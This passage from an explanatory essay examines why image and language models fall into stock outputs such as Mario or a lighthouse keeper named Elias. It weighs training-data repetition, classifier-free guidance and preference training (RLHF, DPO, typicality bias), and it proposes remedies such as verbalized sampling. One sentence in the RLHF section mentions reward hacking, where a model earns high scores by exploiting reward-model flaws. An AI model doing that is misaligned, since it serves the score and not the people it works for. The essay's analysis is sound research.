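The prompts in these studies also differ from ordinary vague requests. Most were real captions from the training set, and some pointed to one picture very precisely. For example, "Ann Graham Lotz" made Stable Diffusion reproduce a photograph of the woman with that name. Such results show that repetition can tie particular words to a particular picture. They are much weaker evidence about "video game plumber", which fits many pictures, though the painting of a wave suggests that the same can happen with generic words.

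### A copied picture and a learned character

Given the prompt "A Photograph of Barack Obama", Stable Diffusion produced a recognisable picture of Obama that did not closely match any training image, so Nasr and colleagues did not count it as memorised. The model had learned what Obama looks like, presumably from many different photographs, and could draw him without copying any of them.

The same seems to be true of famous characters. Even among the most duplicated pictures, Nasr and colleagues found only about one copy for every 3,200 captions they tried. In the CopyCat tests, prompts with characters' names produced about 30 of the 50 characters. The two studies used different models and counted different things, but the gap is so large that copying probably explains only a small part of the effect.

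The image model DeepFloyd IF was trained on deduplicated data, and Webster found only 2 exact copies when he tried 500 prompts chosen for their results on Stable Diffusion 1. But in the CopyCat tests it still produced nearly 34 of the 50 characters when given their names, slightly more than Playground v2.5 did. Deduplication left the model able to produce most of the characters, but without a second version trained with the duplicates included, nobody can tell whether it reduced the number.

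This is to be expected, because deduplication looks for pictures that closely resemble each other. Mario in a go-kart, Mario on a lunchbox and a child dressed as Mario are three different pictures. To remove them all, a developer would have to search for anything depicting Mario. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) similarly distinguishes removing the influence of particular training examples from removing a behaviour or concept that the examples merely represent.

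Repetition can also have an effect when only parts of pictures are repeated. In *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*, Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models on 20,000 distinct strings of symbols generated from an artificial grammar. The grammar used some combinations of symbols much more often than others. The models first learned to write new strings that obeyed the grammar. With further training, they began to reproduce training strings, and they tended to reproduce those made of common combinations first. At the start of this phase, the models also used the most common combinations more often than the grammar did, and the rarer ones less often.

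The same happened with a set of 10,000 celebrity photographs, each labelled for 40 attributes such as "bald" and "wearing lipstick". The model reproduced faces with common attributes earlier in training. Even before it began to copy whole photographs, it overproduced the common attributes in its new faces, which Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues call "slop".

If most pictures of video game plumbers have a red cap, a moustache and blue overalls, a model in this phase would draw those features more often than they occur in the data, even if no picture were repeated. This result calls for caution because it comes from small models trained long enough to make them copy, and stopping when the error on unseen data began to rise generally avoided the problem. It also concerns typical features, which would normally lead to a prototype rather than a famous exemplar. Mario is an exception because he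 is the typical video game plumber.

Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues leave open whether language models behave this way. Even if they do, that would not obviously explain why models write about Elias the lighthouse keeper, who is rare in the training data that Hamilton and Mimno could inspect.

### A model trained without the official pictures

The most direct test would be to remove every picture of a character from the training data and train the model again. The CommonCanvas image models are a rough substitute for this test. Gokaslan, Cooper and colleagues (2024) trained them on about 70 million Flickr pictures, all under Creative Commons licences that permit reuse. Most had no usable caption, so the researchers used another model, BLIP-2, to write captions.

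They expected this to weaken the link between characters and their names. BLIP-2 described a picture of Snoopy as "a black and white cartoon dog with black ears", and when CommonCanvas was given that description, it drew a dog that didn't look like Snoopy. When asked for Elsa from *Frozen* by name, Stable Diffusion 2 drew her, but a small version of CommonCanvas did not.

CommonCanvas did produce other characters, including a Mickey Mouse shown in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024). In *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026) asked a larger version, CommonCanvas-XL-C, for Spider-Man, Darth Vader, Iron Man, SpongeBob and Mickey Mouse by name and got recognisable pictures of each.

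CommonCanvas's training data lacked the studios' artwork, but the model could still learn these characters from personal photographs in the data, such as snapshots from Disney World. Alkhatib and colleagues print a training photograph for each of their five characters. A photograph of someone in a Spider-Man costume shows most of what a model needs to draw Spider-Man.

It's less clear how the model connected the pictures with the names. BLIP-2 had learned from LAION, so it may have named some characters in its captions even though it did not name Snoopy. The connection may also have come from the text encoder, because image models often use one that has already learned from captioned web pictures. *Opt-In Art* (2024) describes an attempt to avoid this in a different model, Blank Canvas Diffusion, by using an encoder that had learned only from text.

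The examples show that CommonCanvas can draw these characters, but not how often it does. Alkhatib and colleagues show only two pictures of each character, made with guidance scales between 10 and 20 and a negative prompt against blurry or distorted results. The attempt to draw Elsa may have failed because the model was smaller, the settings were different, or the data had fewer pictures of her. Yahoo released the Flickr collection behind CommonCanvas in 2014, less than a year after *Frozen* came out.

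Removing a character from a model is therefore difficult. Taking the copyrighted pictures of Spider-Man out of the training data would leave pictures of Spider-Man costumes. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* considers the opposite extreme of removing everything related to comic books, spiders, the colours red and blue, and the human form, which would also remove much that nobody wanted to lose. Even a broad and simple category is hard to remove completely. The developers of Blank Canvas Diffusion wanted only photographs without art, but after filtering, 72 of every 10,000 pictures still contained some, down from 315. At that rate, a collection of ten million photographs would include 72,000 that contain art.

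Removing works from the training data may therefore make a character less likely to appear, but the character could still appear. Alkhatib and colleagues conclude that developers should set and test limits on what a model produces instead of trying to make it resemble one that was never trained on those works.

CommonCanvas is evidence against the idea that a model needs many copies of a few official pictures to learn a character. It is compatible with the broader idea that a model can learn the character from many different pictures. But every prompt that Alkhatib and colleagues report named the character, so they did not test whether a generic description would also produce the character. A few hundred costume photographs might be enough for a model to draw Spider-Man on request, while making him the default for "superhero" might take a far larger share of the data.

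## The case that guidance strength is the cause

A character can appear often in a model's output without making up much of the training data if the sampling method increases his share. Classifier-free guidance may do this in image generators. It makes images match the prompt more closely, and the guidance scale, s, sets how strongly it does so. At a scale of 1 guidance has no effect, and a common setting for Stable Diffusion is 7.5. If guidance causes the stock answers, a model that has learned about many kinds of plumber could still draw Mario nearly every time it is asked for one, and lowering the scale would bring back the others without retraining.

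### Two predictions and one number

A low temperature makes a language model stick to its most likely words, but diffusion models have no obvious counterpart. Ho and Salimans note in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) that direct attempts to create one, such as shrinking the random noise during sampling, give blurry pictures. An earlier method steered the picture with a separate image classifier that developers had to train on noisy pictures. Ho and Salimans removed the classifier by having the diffusion model make two predictions instead of one.

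During training, the program blanks out the caption for a random fraction of the pictures. Fractions of 10% and 20% worked about equally well in their tests, and 50% worked worse. The network therefore learns to estimate the noise in a picture both with a caption and without one. When a user asks for a picture, the program runs the network twice at every step, once with the prompt and once with a blank, and combines the two noise estimates:

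guided estimate = ε(blank) + s × [ε(prompt) − ε(blank)]

The term in brackets is the difference the prompt makes. Suppose that, for one pixel, the network estimates 0.2 with a blank prompt and 0.3 with the real one. At s = 0 the guided estimate is 0.2, so the prompt has no effect. At s = 1 it is 0.3, the same as with ordinary prompting. At s = 7.5 it is 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.1 = 0.95. *Understanding Diffusion Models* (2022) explains that when s is above 1, the sampler also moves away from what the model would draw without a prompt.

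### Which pictures gain

Apart from its sign and a scaling factor, a noise estimate is the slope of log p(x), where x is the noisy picture and p(x) its probability. Removing the estimated noise therefore moves the picture uphill, towards more probable ones. The bracket in the formula corresponds to the slope of log p(x | prompt) − log p(x). By Bayes' rule, this difference equals log p(prompt | x) plus a constant that is the same for every picture. So guidance seems to aim at a distribution proportional to

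p(x) × p(prompt | x)ˢ

Guidance weights each picture by the product of two factors, how common the picture is without a prompt and how well it predicts the prompt's words. When the guidance strength s is 1, this product gives the ordinary conditional distribution. Raising s magnifies only the second factor.

In the toy example, the model gives Mario 60% and ordinary plumbers 40%. If the two are equally common overall, this split comes entirely from the prompt, which is 1.5 times as likely given a picture of Mario as given one of an ordinary plumber. At a guidance scale of 7.5, the odds become 1.5 to the power 7.5, or about 21 to 1, so Mario appears about 95% of the time.

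The assumption about overall frequency matters a great deal. Suppose instead that Mario is three times as common overall, but that a picture of an ordinary plumber predicts the words twice as well. The odds at s = 1 are again 3 × ½ = 1.5 to 1, and a user who saw only unguided pictures could not tell the two cases apart. Guidance pulls them in opposite directions:

| Guidance scale | Mario's share if both are equally common overall | Mario's share if he is three times as common but fits the words half as well |
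|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 69% | 43% |
| 3 | 77% | 27% |
| 5 | 88% | 9% |
| 7.5 | 95% | 2% |

In the middle column, guidance has the same effect as a temperature of 1/s. In the right-hand column, it removes the most frequent answer almost completely. *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* (2026) describes guidance as concentrating probability around the dominant modes of the conditional distribution. This description is accurate only when the most frequent pictures also fit the words best.

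It is unclear which column is closer to the truth for Mario. On the web, a picture of him is probably captioned "Mario" far more often than "video game plumber". An unknown plumber from a small game has no famous name, so his captions may well describe him in general terms. But the keywords "videogame, plumber" consistently produced Mario in the CopyCat tests, so image models do link these words to him strongly. The argument also depends on how strongly they link these words to anyone else, and we don't have that figure.

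### How far real sampling departs from the target

The 95% is also only a guide, because guided sampling does not produce the target distribution. Guidance combines the prompted and unprompted estimates at every noise level, but adding noise to a product of two distributions gives a different result from multiplying the noisy versions. Bradley and Nakkiran (2024) prove this in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, using a case simple enough to solve exactly. Each "picture" is a single number drawn from a bell curve, with variance 2 without a prompt and 1 with it. At a scale of 7.5, their formulas give a target variance of about 0.24. A sampler that adds fresh noise at each step gives a variance of 0.14, and one that adds none gives 0.011. In this example, guided sampling makes the output much narrower than the target, and the choice of sampler matters as much as the scale.

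Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, solve a case closer to the plumber example. They represent the prompted distribution as several separate clusters and the unprompted one as a single broad cloud, since unprompted pictures tend to be poor and indistinct. Guidance then exaggerates whatever distinguishes each cluster from the average, and it bunches the results around the picture the sampler would make if the starting noise were zero everywhere.

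The second effect was tested on the image model FLUX-Klein-9B with prompts whose unguided pictures split almost evenly between two kinds, such as a subject facing left or right, or a flower in one of two colours. Each prompt was run with the same 512 sets of starting noise at every guidance scale. As the scale rose, more of the pictures were of the same kind as the central picture. This is direct evidence that guidance can turn an even split into a preference. Fit to the words alone can't easily explain the shift, since a horse facing left fits the word "horse" as well as one facing right.

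The growth had a limit, though, since both the theory and the test left some variety even at high guidance scales. If the same holds for characters, guidance could make Mario more common than the model's learned probabilities imply, but an image generator that draws him nearly every time may have learned probabilities that already favoured him. However, the theory requires all the clusters to have the same shape and lie equally far from the centre, which is unlikely for real pictures.

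### The price of a better picture

Developers use guidance because unguided pictures are often incoherent and follow the prompt badly. Ho and Salimans measured the trade-off on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs sorted into classes such as dog breeds, with class labels in place of prompts. They used two scores. The Fréchet inception distance, or FID, compares a whole set of generated pictures with a set of real ones, so it gets worse if the generated set lacks variety. The Inception score rises when an image classifier can recognise the pictures confidently. These are the results for their larger pictures, with 256 sampling steps:

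| Guidance scale | FID (lower is better) | Inception score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.27 | 82 |
| 1.3 | 2.43 | 158 |
| 2 | 7.86 | 298 |
| 5 | 21.53 | 421 |

A small amount of guidance brought the set of generated images closer to real photographs, so guidance does not always move a model away from its data. With more guidance, each image became easier to recognise, but the set as a whole became less like the real photographs. Ho and Salimans saw variety fall and colours become oversaturated, and they warned that the loss of variety could do harm where the data under-represents some groups.

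A user who makes one picture at a time sees the gain in quality from a high guidance scale but not the loss in variety, which gives developers a reason to set the scale high. The difference in quality also complicates the most obvious test of whether guidance is the cause. If someone asked for a video game plumber at scales of 1 and 7.5 and found fewer Marios at 1, part of the drop might come from plumbers drawn too badly to recognise.

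### Copies that depend on when guidance starts

The clearest evidence that guidance can bring out one particular picture comes from research on copied training images. This research builds on a signal that Wen, Liu and colleagues (2024) found in the bracket of the guidance formula, which is the difference between the prompted and unprompted estimates. The starting noise usually has a strong influence on a picture's layout and colours, but it hardly matters when the model has memorised the prompt. In *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models*, they reasoned that the text must have an unusually strong influence in these cases, so the difference should be large.

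They measured the size of that difference for 500 memorised prompts, which Webster had found to produce full or partial copies in Stable Diffusion 1, and for 2,000 other prompts. After one step of a single generation, before any picture existed, a randomly chosen memorised prompt had a larger difference than a randomly chosen other prompt 96% of the time. A threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the other prompts correctly flagged 76% of the memorised ones.

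Jain and colleagues used this signal to find out when the copying happens. They call a training picture an attractor if guided sampling ends close to it from practically any starting noise. Its attraction basin is the set of intermediate states, each a noisy picture at a certain noise level, from which guided sampling will very probably end there. In symbols, a state (x, t) belongs to the basin if

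P(the guided result from (x, t) lies within ε of the attractor) > 1 − δ

where ε is a small visual distance and δ a small probability. They picture the basin as a funnel, broad at the start of sampling and narrower as the noise falls.

If the program begins without guidance, the picture can drift out of the funnel. Jain and colleagues call the moment when this happens the transition point, and it comes just after a steep fall in the difference that Wen and colleagues measured. In one test, Jain and colleagues used a headline about the musician St. Vincent's radio show on Apple Music as the prompt. Sampling took 50 steps, numbered on a scale that counted down from about 1,000 to 0. The model returned the memorised picture when guidance began at 779 or earlier, but made a new picture when guidance began one step later, at 759.

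Both runs used the same prompt, network and starting noise, so guidance in the early steps was necessary for that copy. This is stronger evidence than any correlation. But the funnel exists because training tied the headline to one picture. Guidance amplified that link, so the training data and guidance both contributed to the copy.

Some trajectories leave the basin late, and pictures suffer if guidance begins too near the end. Jain and colleagues therefore also tried opposite guidance, which reverses the sign of the push at first:

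early estimate = ε(blank) − s × [ε(prompt) − ε(blank)]

Starting with opposite guidance drives the picture out of the funnel that leads to the training picture sooner, and the program then switches to normal guidance. On 500 memorised prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.4, the average similarity to the training picture was 0.55 with ordinary guidance, 0.30 with a delayed start, and 0.26 with opposite guidance first. Many close copies still appeared, as the 95th-percentile similarity fell only from 0.93 to 0.87. The pictures also matched their prompts slightly less well.

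For prompts that the model has not memorised, the difference stays low and nearly flat, so there is no transition point. If Mario appears in a new pose each time, the images are not copies of any one picture, and the basin as defined does not apply to them. One could widen the definition by replacing "within ε of the attractor" with "recognisable as Mario", then check whether starting guidance late produces plumbers other than Mario. Jain and colleagues did not try this with characters.

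A milder version of the pull seems to affect ordinary prompts. Li, Liu and Kawaguchi (2026), in *Initialization is Half the Battle*, took 1,000 prompts, drew ten sets of starting noise for each, and measured how far the prompt moved the model's first guess at the finished picture. The further it moved the guess, the less the ten pictures varied, with a rank correlation of −0.4. This moderate correlation may partly reflect how specific the prompts were, since a specific prompt could both pull harder and leave less room for variety. Their remedy keeps the guidance scale unchanged and shifts the starting noise to places where the pull is weaker. In an artificial test with nine clusters, ordinary starting noise reached five and the shifted noise reached all nine.

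### When a stronger push works against the default

Guidance can also work against a default if the user's words rule the default out. In *When a Larger Guidance Scale Repairs Text-to-Video Failures*, Kang and Zwicker (2026) studied video models that ignore part of a request. One prompt described a wave rushing in and flattening a sandcastle on a beach. The model produced a good video of a sandcastle on a beach, but no wave came.

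Kang and Zwicker call the request without its difficult part the default prompt. Unlike "video game plumber", the original request specified the wave, but the model produced what it would have supplied without that detail. To check this, they generated eight videos from default prompts alone for each type of failure, one per category. A judging model found the expected default in 8 of 8 videos for requests with a late event, such as the wave, and in 6 of 8 for rare combinations, such as a snowy beach. For requests to leave something out, it found the default in 4 of 8, but the check means little for this type because a video of "a highway at sunset" may happen to have no vehicles. The samples are small, but the results fit the idea that the failed video is a response to an easier prompt.

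They then raised the guidance scale of the video model Mochi from 4.5 to 9.0 and ran 400 prompts of each type, all written to provoke failures:

| Type of request | Failure rate at 4.5 | Failure rate at 9.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Rare combination (a snowy beach) | 47.2% | 29.7% |
| Something left out (a highway with no vehicles) | 36.5% | 40.7% |
| Late event (a wave flattens the sandcastle) | 49.5% | 52.7% |

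The larger guidance scale improved only the rare combinations. It repaired 54% of those failures, but in a smaller test, generating again with new starting noise repaired about 33%. With the starting noise held fixed, the larger scale repaired 60 videos and broke 31, so the benefit is real but smaller than the raw repair rates suggest. The same scale applies to every frame, which may be why raising it could not make a wave arrive late. For the highway, mentioning vehicles at all may push the model towards them, and raising the scale does not reverse that effect.

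The size of the model's reaction helped to predict which rare combinations a larger scale would repair. Kang and Zwicker compared the noise estimates for the full request and the default prompt, and divided the difference by the whole effect of the text:

demand = ‖ε(full request) − ε(default prompt)‖ / ‖ε(full request) − ε(blank)‖

A value near 0 means that adding "snowy" barely changes the model's prediction, which leaves little for guidance to multiply. The larger scale fixed about 65% of failures above a threshold of 0.59 and about 39% below it, the latter close to the rate from generating again.

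This agrees with the target formula. A tropical beach is a common image but fits the word "snowy" poorly, so a larger scale should make it less likely. Mario fits every word of "video game plumber", so nothing in that prompt would cause a larger scale to make him less likely. A larger scale would help a user who asked for a bald plumber in a green suit, provided that the model responded to those words at all.

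On a second video model, CogVideoX, the results were the opposite. Raising the guidance scale from 7 to 12 increased the failure rate for rare combinations from 51.8% to 71.8%. Of the 103 requests that failed only at the higher scale, 33 produced no coherent scene, but 70 produced good videos of the common version, such as a sunrise without the requested stars. The failure rate for requests to leave something out, which had not improved on Mochi, fell from 38.8% to 25.5%. Raising the scale can therefore strengthen a default in one model and weaken it in another, and the target formula does not predict which.

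### Models without a guidance setting

Running the network twice at each step is slow, so developers often distil a guided model by training a single network to reproduce the guided results in one pass. Pfrommer and colleagues point out that the new network inherits any skew that guidance introduced. Guidance may therefore be the cause of a model's defaults even if the model runs without it.

HunyuanVideo, another video model in Kang and Zwicker's study, has a guidance scale setting, but the number is just an input that the network learned to respond to during training. Changing it is a different operation from changing s, so Kang and Zwicker did not raise it. Setting such a number to 1 would not show what the model would have drawn if nobody had ever used guidance.

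Over-production can happen without guidance. López Amado and colleagues trained a small model that used no guidance, and it still over-produced the most heavily repeated pictures.

Language models are the larger problem for the guidance explanation. A chatbot ordinarily draws each word from one set of probabilities, with no second prediction to push away from. Researchers have adapted guidance to language models, and Pfrommer and colleagues note that it makes them follow prompts more closely, but these models don't normally use it. Chatbots still keep writing about Elias and his lighthouse, so the cause must be the temperature or the word probabilities themselves, which post-training changes.

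## The case that training on human preferences is the cause

Preference alignment trains a model on people's choices between answers. If those people tend to prefer familiar answers, the model should become more predictable than the text it learned from. That would explain why chatbots repeat themselves even though they don't normally use guidance. It might also explain why chatbots from different companies have similar habits, if the people who rate their answers have similar tastes.

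### How choices become a reward

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, divide the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), into three steps. Developers begin by training a base model to imitate good answers. This model then writes pairs of answers to the same prompts, and people pick the one they prefer. Asked to suggest a drink, for example, it may propose coffee in one answer and tea in the other. The developers use these choices to fit a second network, called a reward model, which gives each answer y a score r(y). They adjust the scores to predict the choices as well as possible under this rule:

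P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

Equal scores predict an even split, and a lead of one point predicts that people will prefer the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time.

In the last step, the language model writes more answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model to earn higher scores. A penalty limits how far it drifts from its starting point:

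objective = average reward − β × KL(tuned model ‖ starting model)

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and β sets how heavily that difference is penalized. Without the penalty, even a slight majority preference would determine every answer. If 51% of people prefer coffee to tea, coffee gets a slightly higher score, and the model maximizes its score by suggesting coffee every time. The penalty also guards against reward hacking, in which a model gets high scores by exploiting flaws in the reward model.

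Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular alternative, skips the reward model and trains directly on pairs of chosen and rejected answers. DPO is derived from the same objective (Song, 2026, *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*), so the arguments below apply to it too.

### Mode-seeking and the two directions of KL

KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ, but its value depends on which one comes first. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on tuning image models, gives both versions for a target distribution q and a model p:

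forward KL = Σ q ln(q/p)

reverse KL = Σ p ln(p/q)

The forward version weights each outcome by its share of the target, and the reverse version weights it by its share of the model's output. If the target is 60% Mario and 40% ordinary plumbers, the two versions penalise extra Marios very differently:

| Mario's share of the output | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.31 | 0.23 |
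| 99% | 1.18 | 0.46 |
| 100% | infinite | 0.51 |

Pretraining in effect minimises forward KL, so a model can't drop the ordinary plumbers altogether. Under reverse KL, dropping them gives a divergence of only 0.51. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) therefore associates forward KL with mode covering and reverse KL with mode seeking, in which a model can concentrate on one probable kind of output and ignore others. The penalty in preference training is a reverse KL, and *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) calls it mode-seeking in both RLHF and DPO.

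This label explains less than it seems to. KL divergence has a minimum of zero in either direction, and a model reaches it by matching the target exactly. *Optimistic Reinforcement Learning by Forward Kullback-Leibler Divergence Optimization* (2021) notes that the two directions lead to different results mainly when the model is too simple to match the target. A single bell curve can't fit a target with two peaks, so reverse KL places it on one peak and forward KL stretches it across both. A language model, however, can give one continuation a probability of 60% and another 40%. If preference training makes Mario more common, the likelier reason is that it changes the target.

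### When raters like the familiar

The new target follows from the objective in two lines. For a single prompt, let p₀(y) be the starting model's probability for the answer y, and p(y) the tuned model's. The objective is

Σ p(y) r(y) − β Σ p(y) ln[p(y) / p₀(y)]

Moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

−β Σ p(y) ln[p(y) / (p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β))]

Apart from a constant, this is −β times the reverse KL between the tuned model and a distribution proportional to p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β). The objective is highest when that KL is zero, so the ideal tuned model is

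p(y) proportional to p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves the same result and adds that every answer the starting model could give keeps a probability above zero, so ordinary plumbers may become rare but not impossible. If raters like Mario and the ordinary plumber equally well, both get the same reward and the 60/40 split doesn't change.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters do not treat equally good answers equally. They propose that the reward contains a bonus for typical text, and they use the starting model's own probabilities to measure how typical an answer is:

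r(y) = quality(y) + α ln p₀(y)

They also include a noise term, which depends only on the prompt and cancels out. The number α is the strength of the typicality bias. Putting this reward into the formula for the tuned model produces a factor exp(α ln p₀(y) / β), which equals p₀(y) to the power α/β. The result is

p(y) proportional to p₀(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(quality(y)/β)

Among answers of equal quality, only the first factor matters. With α/β = 5, it is the sixth power of the starting probability. Mario's odds of 1.5 to 1 become 1.5⁶, or about 11 to 1, so the 60/40 split becomes about 92/8. Sampling from the starting model at a temperature of 1/6 would have the same effect, but training builds the change into the model's probabilities, so it is present even at a temperature of 1.

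Zhang and colleagues describe typicality as the tiebreaker when many answers are about equally good, as with a joke or a story. For a sum, which has only one right answer, quality decides the outcome. This account fits the fact that default answers are most noticeable when a request leaves a lot open.

The formula applies to whole answers, so sharpening can turn a minority subject into the default if the model always writes about it in the same way. Suppose a starting model gives 1% to each of 60 different stories about Mario and 40% to a single story about a lighthouse keeper. Mario appears 60% of the time, but after the sixth power the lighthouse story has practically all the probability. This could produce a stock default like Elias, but only if the starting model already repeats him. Typicality bias alone would not pick him out from human writing, where he is rare.

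### How strong the taste is

Psychologists have long known that people tend to like things they have seen before and to find text truer and better when it is easy to process. Zhang and colleagues looked for this tendency in HelpSteer, a training dataset of answers that people had rated separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers with the same prompt and the same correctness rating, then used two large base models to calculate each answer's probability per token.

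The more probable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65, and each one-standard-deviation increase in typicality multiplied an answer's odds of getting the higher rating by 1.42 to 1.47. In four other preference datasets, the preferred answer was the more probable one about 54–62% of the time. That evidence is weaker because the researchers couldn't match those answers on correctness, and in one of the datasets GPT-4 made the choices instead of people.

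Even in HelpSteer, some of the effect may come from a preference for clear writing, since two answers can be equally correct while one is clearer. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites earlier work in which raising the temperature, which makes text less probable, reduced coherence more reliably than it increased novelty. Raters who prefer the more probable answer may therefore be avoiding incoherence rather than novelty.

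The estimate of α is also hard to use in the formula, because Zhang and colleagues derived the formula for the log-probability of the whole answer but estimated α from the average log-probability per token. In an answer of 100 tokens, the average is a hundredth of the total, so an α of 0.57 for the average corresponds to 0.0057 for the total. With β at 0.1, one of the values that Xiao and colleagues tried, the exponent is then about 1.06 instead of 6.7, and a 60/40 split becomes only 61/39. An exponent this close to 1 could still matter, because whole answers can differ greatly in probability. An answer that was a million times as probable as another would become about 2.2 million times as probable. But the measurements show only that raters lean towards familiar text, not that this preference is strong enough to produce a 92/8 split, let alone a collapse.

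Developers increasingly use language models in place of human raters, which could create a feedback loop. A model that writes predictable text might also favor it when judging, and so make the next model even more predictable. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* offers some evidence against this, since post-training made a model's writing more predictable but barely shifted its judgments toward predictable text.

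### Preference collapse

Xiao and colleagues describe a bias that would remain even if raters had no special liking for familiar text and the reward model captured their preferences perfectly. Their goal is preference matching, so if 70% of people prefer apples to oranges, the model should favour apples 70% of the time. Standard preference training misses this goal because its formula still includes the starting model's probabilities.

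When β is 1, the tuned model's odds are the starting model's odds multiplied by the raters' odds. Suppose that raters prefer the ordinary plumber to Mario by 60 to 40. Mario's share should then be 40%, but the actual result depends on where training began:

| Mario's share in the starting model | Mario's share after training |
|---|---|
| 50% | 40% |
| 60% | 50% |
| 90% | 86% |
| 99% | 99% (rounded from 98.5%) |

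The trained model matches the raters only if the starting model gave every answer equally often. In the last row, the raters' preference for the ordinary plumber has almost no effect. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme version preference collapse, in which a minority preference has practically no influence on the trained model. This can happen even to a majority preference if the starting model rarely gave the preferred answer. They also show that replacing KL with other measures from the same mathematical family doesn't help, because the starting model is still part of the calculation.

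Xiao and colleagues looked for this imbalance in two models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, by generating two answers to each prompt and comparing their probabilities. The starting model often gave one answer nearly all the probability, while the reward model's preferences were more even. But they suspect that length explains some of the imbalance, because every additional word lowers an answer's probability. A short answer about an unknown plumber could be far more probable than a long one about Mario, so these comparisons are weak evidence of which subjects a model favours.

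The proposed remedy rewards variety in the output instead of closeness to the starting model. In its plain form, this ruined the smaller model's writing. Perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable, reached 2,344, compared with about 7 under standard training. A revised version rewarded variety only among answers that the starting model considered reasonably probable. It reduced the mismatch with the reward model's preferences from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT. The plain version's failure shows that the starting model is hard to do without, because the probabilities that carry its biases into the tuned model also keep the text readable.

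This mechanism preserves a default but doesn't by itself strengthen it. If raters are evenly split, a starting share of 60% stays at 60%. But a small β can strengthen a default because it magnifies any difference in reward. A 51–49 preference for Mario corresponds to odds of only 1.04 to 1. If the model starts from an even split, those odds become 1.5 to 1 when β is 0.1 and 55 to 1 when β is 0.01, which would make Mario 98% of the output. A slight preference for a famous character could therefore be enough to make it dominate, even if raters have no general taste for typical text.

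### Narrowing without preference data

Raters' preferences don't seem to be the whole cause, because in one family of models, Tulu 3, variety fell before preference training began. Tulu 3's developers released versions from several stages of training. Zhang and colleagues had each version continue poems and measured how much its outputs differed from one another. The score fell from 45.4% for the base model to 20.8% after instruction tuning, when the model had only imitated example answers, and then to 10.8% after DPO, the preference-training stage. Each stage roughly halved the score, but about 70% of the total drop in points came before any training on preferences.

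The amount of diversity lost at each stage of post-training differs between models. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed two versions of a model, called Think and Instruct, through the same three kinds of post-training. Think lost 62% of the base model's diversity during the imitation stage, compared with 38% for Instruct. DPO then removed more diversity from Instruct than from Think, which had little left. On three mathematics and coding tasks, DPO made Think's answers slightly more varied.

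The paper attributes Think's early loss of diversity to the sameness of its training answers, which came from two teacher models. If those teachers had themselves gone through preference training, their answers could reflect human raters' tastes, so the imitation stage is not a clean test of training without human preferences. Imitation training also doesn't always reduce diversity. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that it can increase it as well.

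Reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check is a cleaner test, because the reward depends only on whether the answer is right. On a set of school mathematics problems, Instruct lost diversity equal to 37% of the base model's during this stage. *SAGE* (2026) also describes training as concentrating on the kinds of solution that the starting model already favoured. The formula for the ideal tuned model doesn't predict this among correct solutions, which earn the same reward and so should keep their relative shares. One possible reason is that training can reinforce only the solutions the model generates, and it rarely generates unusual ones.

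In an early study, *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration*, Hamilton (2024) collected 4,374 stories from three OpenAI models, using prompts that varied the supposed author's education, ethnicity, gender and sexual orientation. The newest model, gpt-3.5-turbo, repeated itself most, often using names such as Amara, Rachel and Mary whatever author the prompt described. Hamilton suspected that too much alignment was the cause, but the second-newest model, text-davinci-003, had also gone through preference training and was much less repetitive. Preference training alone was evidently not enough to cause the problem. The amount or kind of training may matter, and so may the further tuning for conversation that gpt-3.5-turbo received.

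### Verbalized sampling

Zhang and colleagues also propose verbalized sampling, a way to recover variety without retraining. The user asks for five jokes about coffee with a probability for each, instead of just one joke. The user can also ask for answers whose probabilities are all below a threshold, and lowering the threshold makes the answers more varied.

The reasoning starts from the worst case, a model that always returns the most probable answer to a prompt. When asked for one joke, it gives the most typical joke. When asked for a list, it gives the most typical list, which contains several jokes but doesn't show how common each should be. When asked for jokes with their probabilities, it gives the most typical description of a whole distribution of jokes, which Zhang and colleagues expect to approximate what the base model learned. A program can then draw a joke according to those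 probabilities.

One test asked for stories beginning "Without a goodbye". Direct requests kept producing a woman named Elara who had vanished, leaving her side of the bed cold. Verbalized sampling produced an email from a friend who was moving to Patagonia, the last star in the universe going out, and a DJ collapsing in the middle of a song. Across poems, stories and jokes, it increased an automatic measure of diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 over direct requests. People who compared pairs of outputs, on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), also noticed a difference:

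| | One answer per request | A list of answers | Answers with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all of the improvement came from asking for a list. The probabilities seem to have mattered more for poems and stories.

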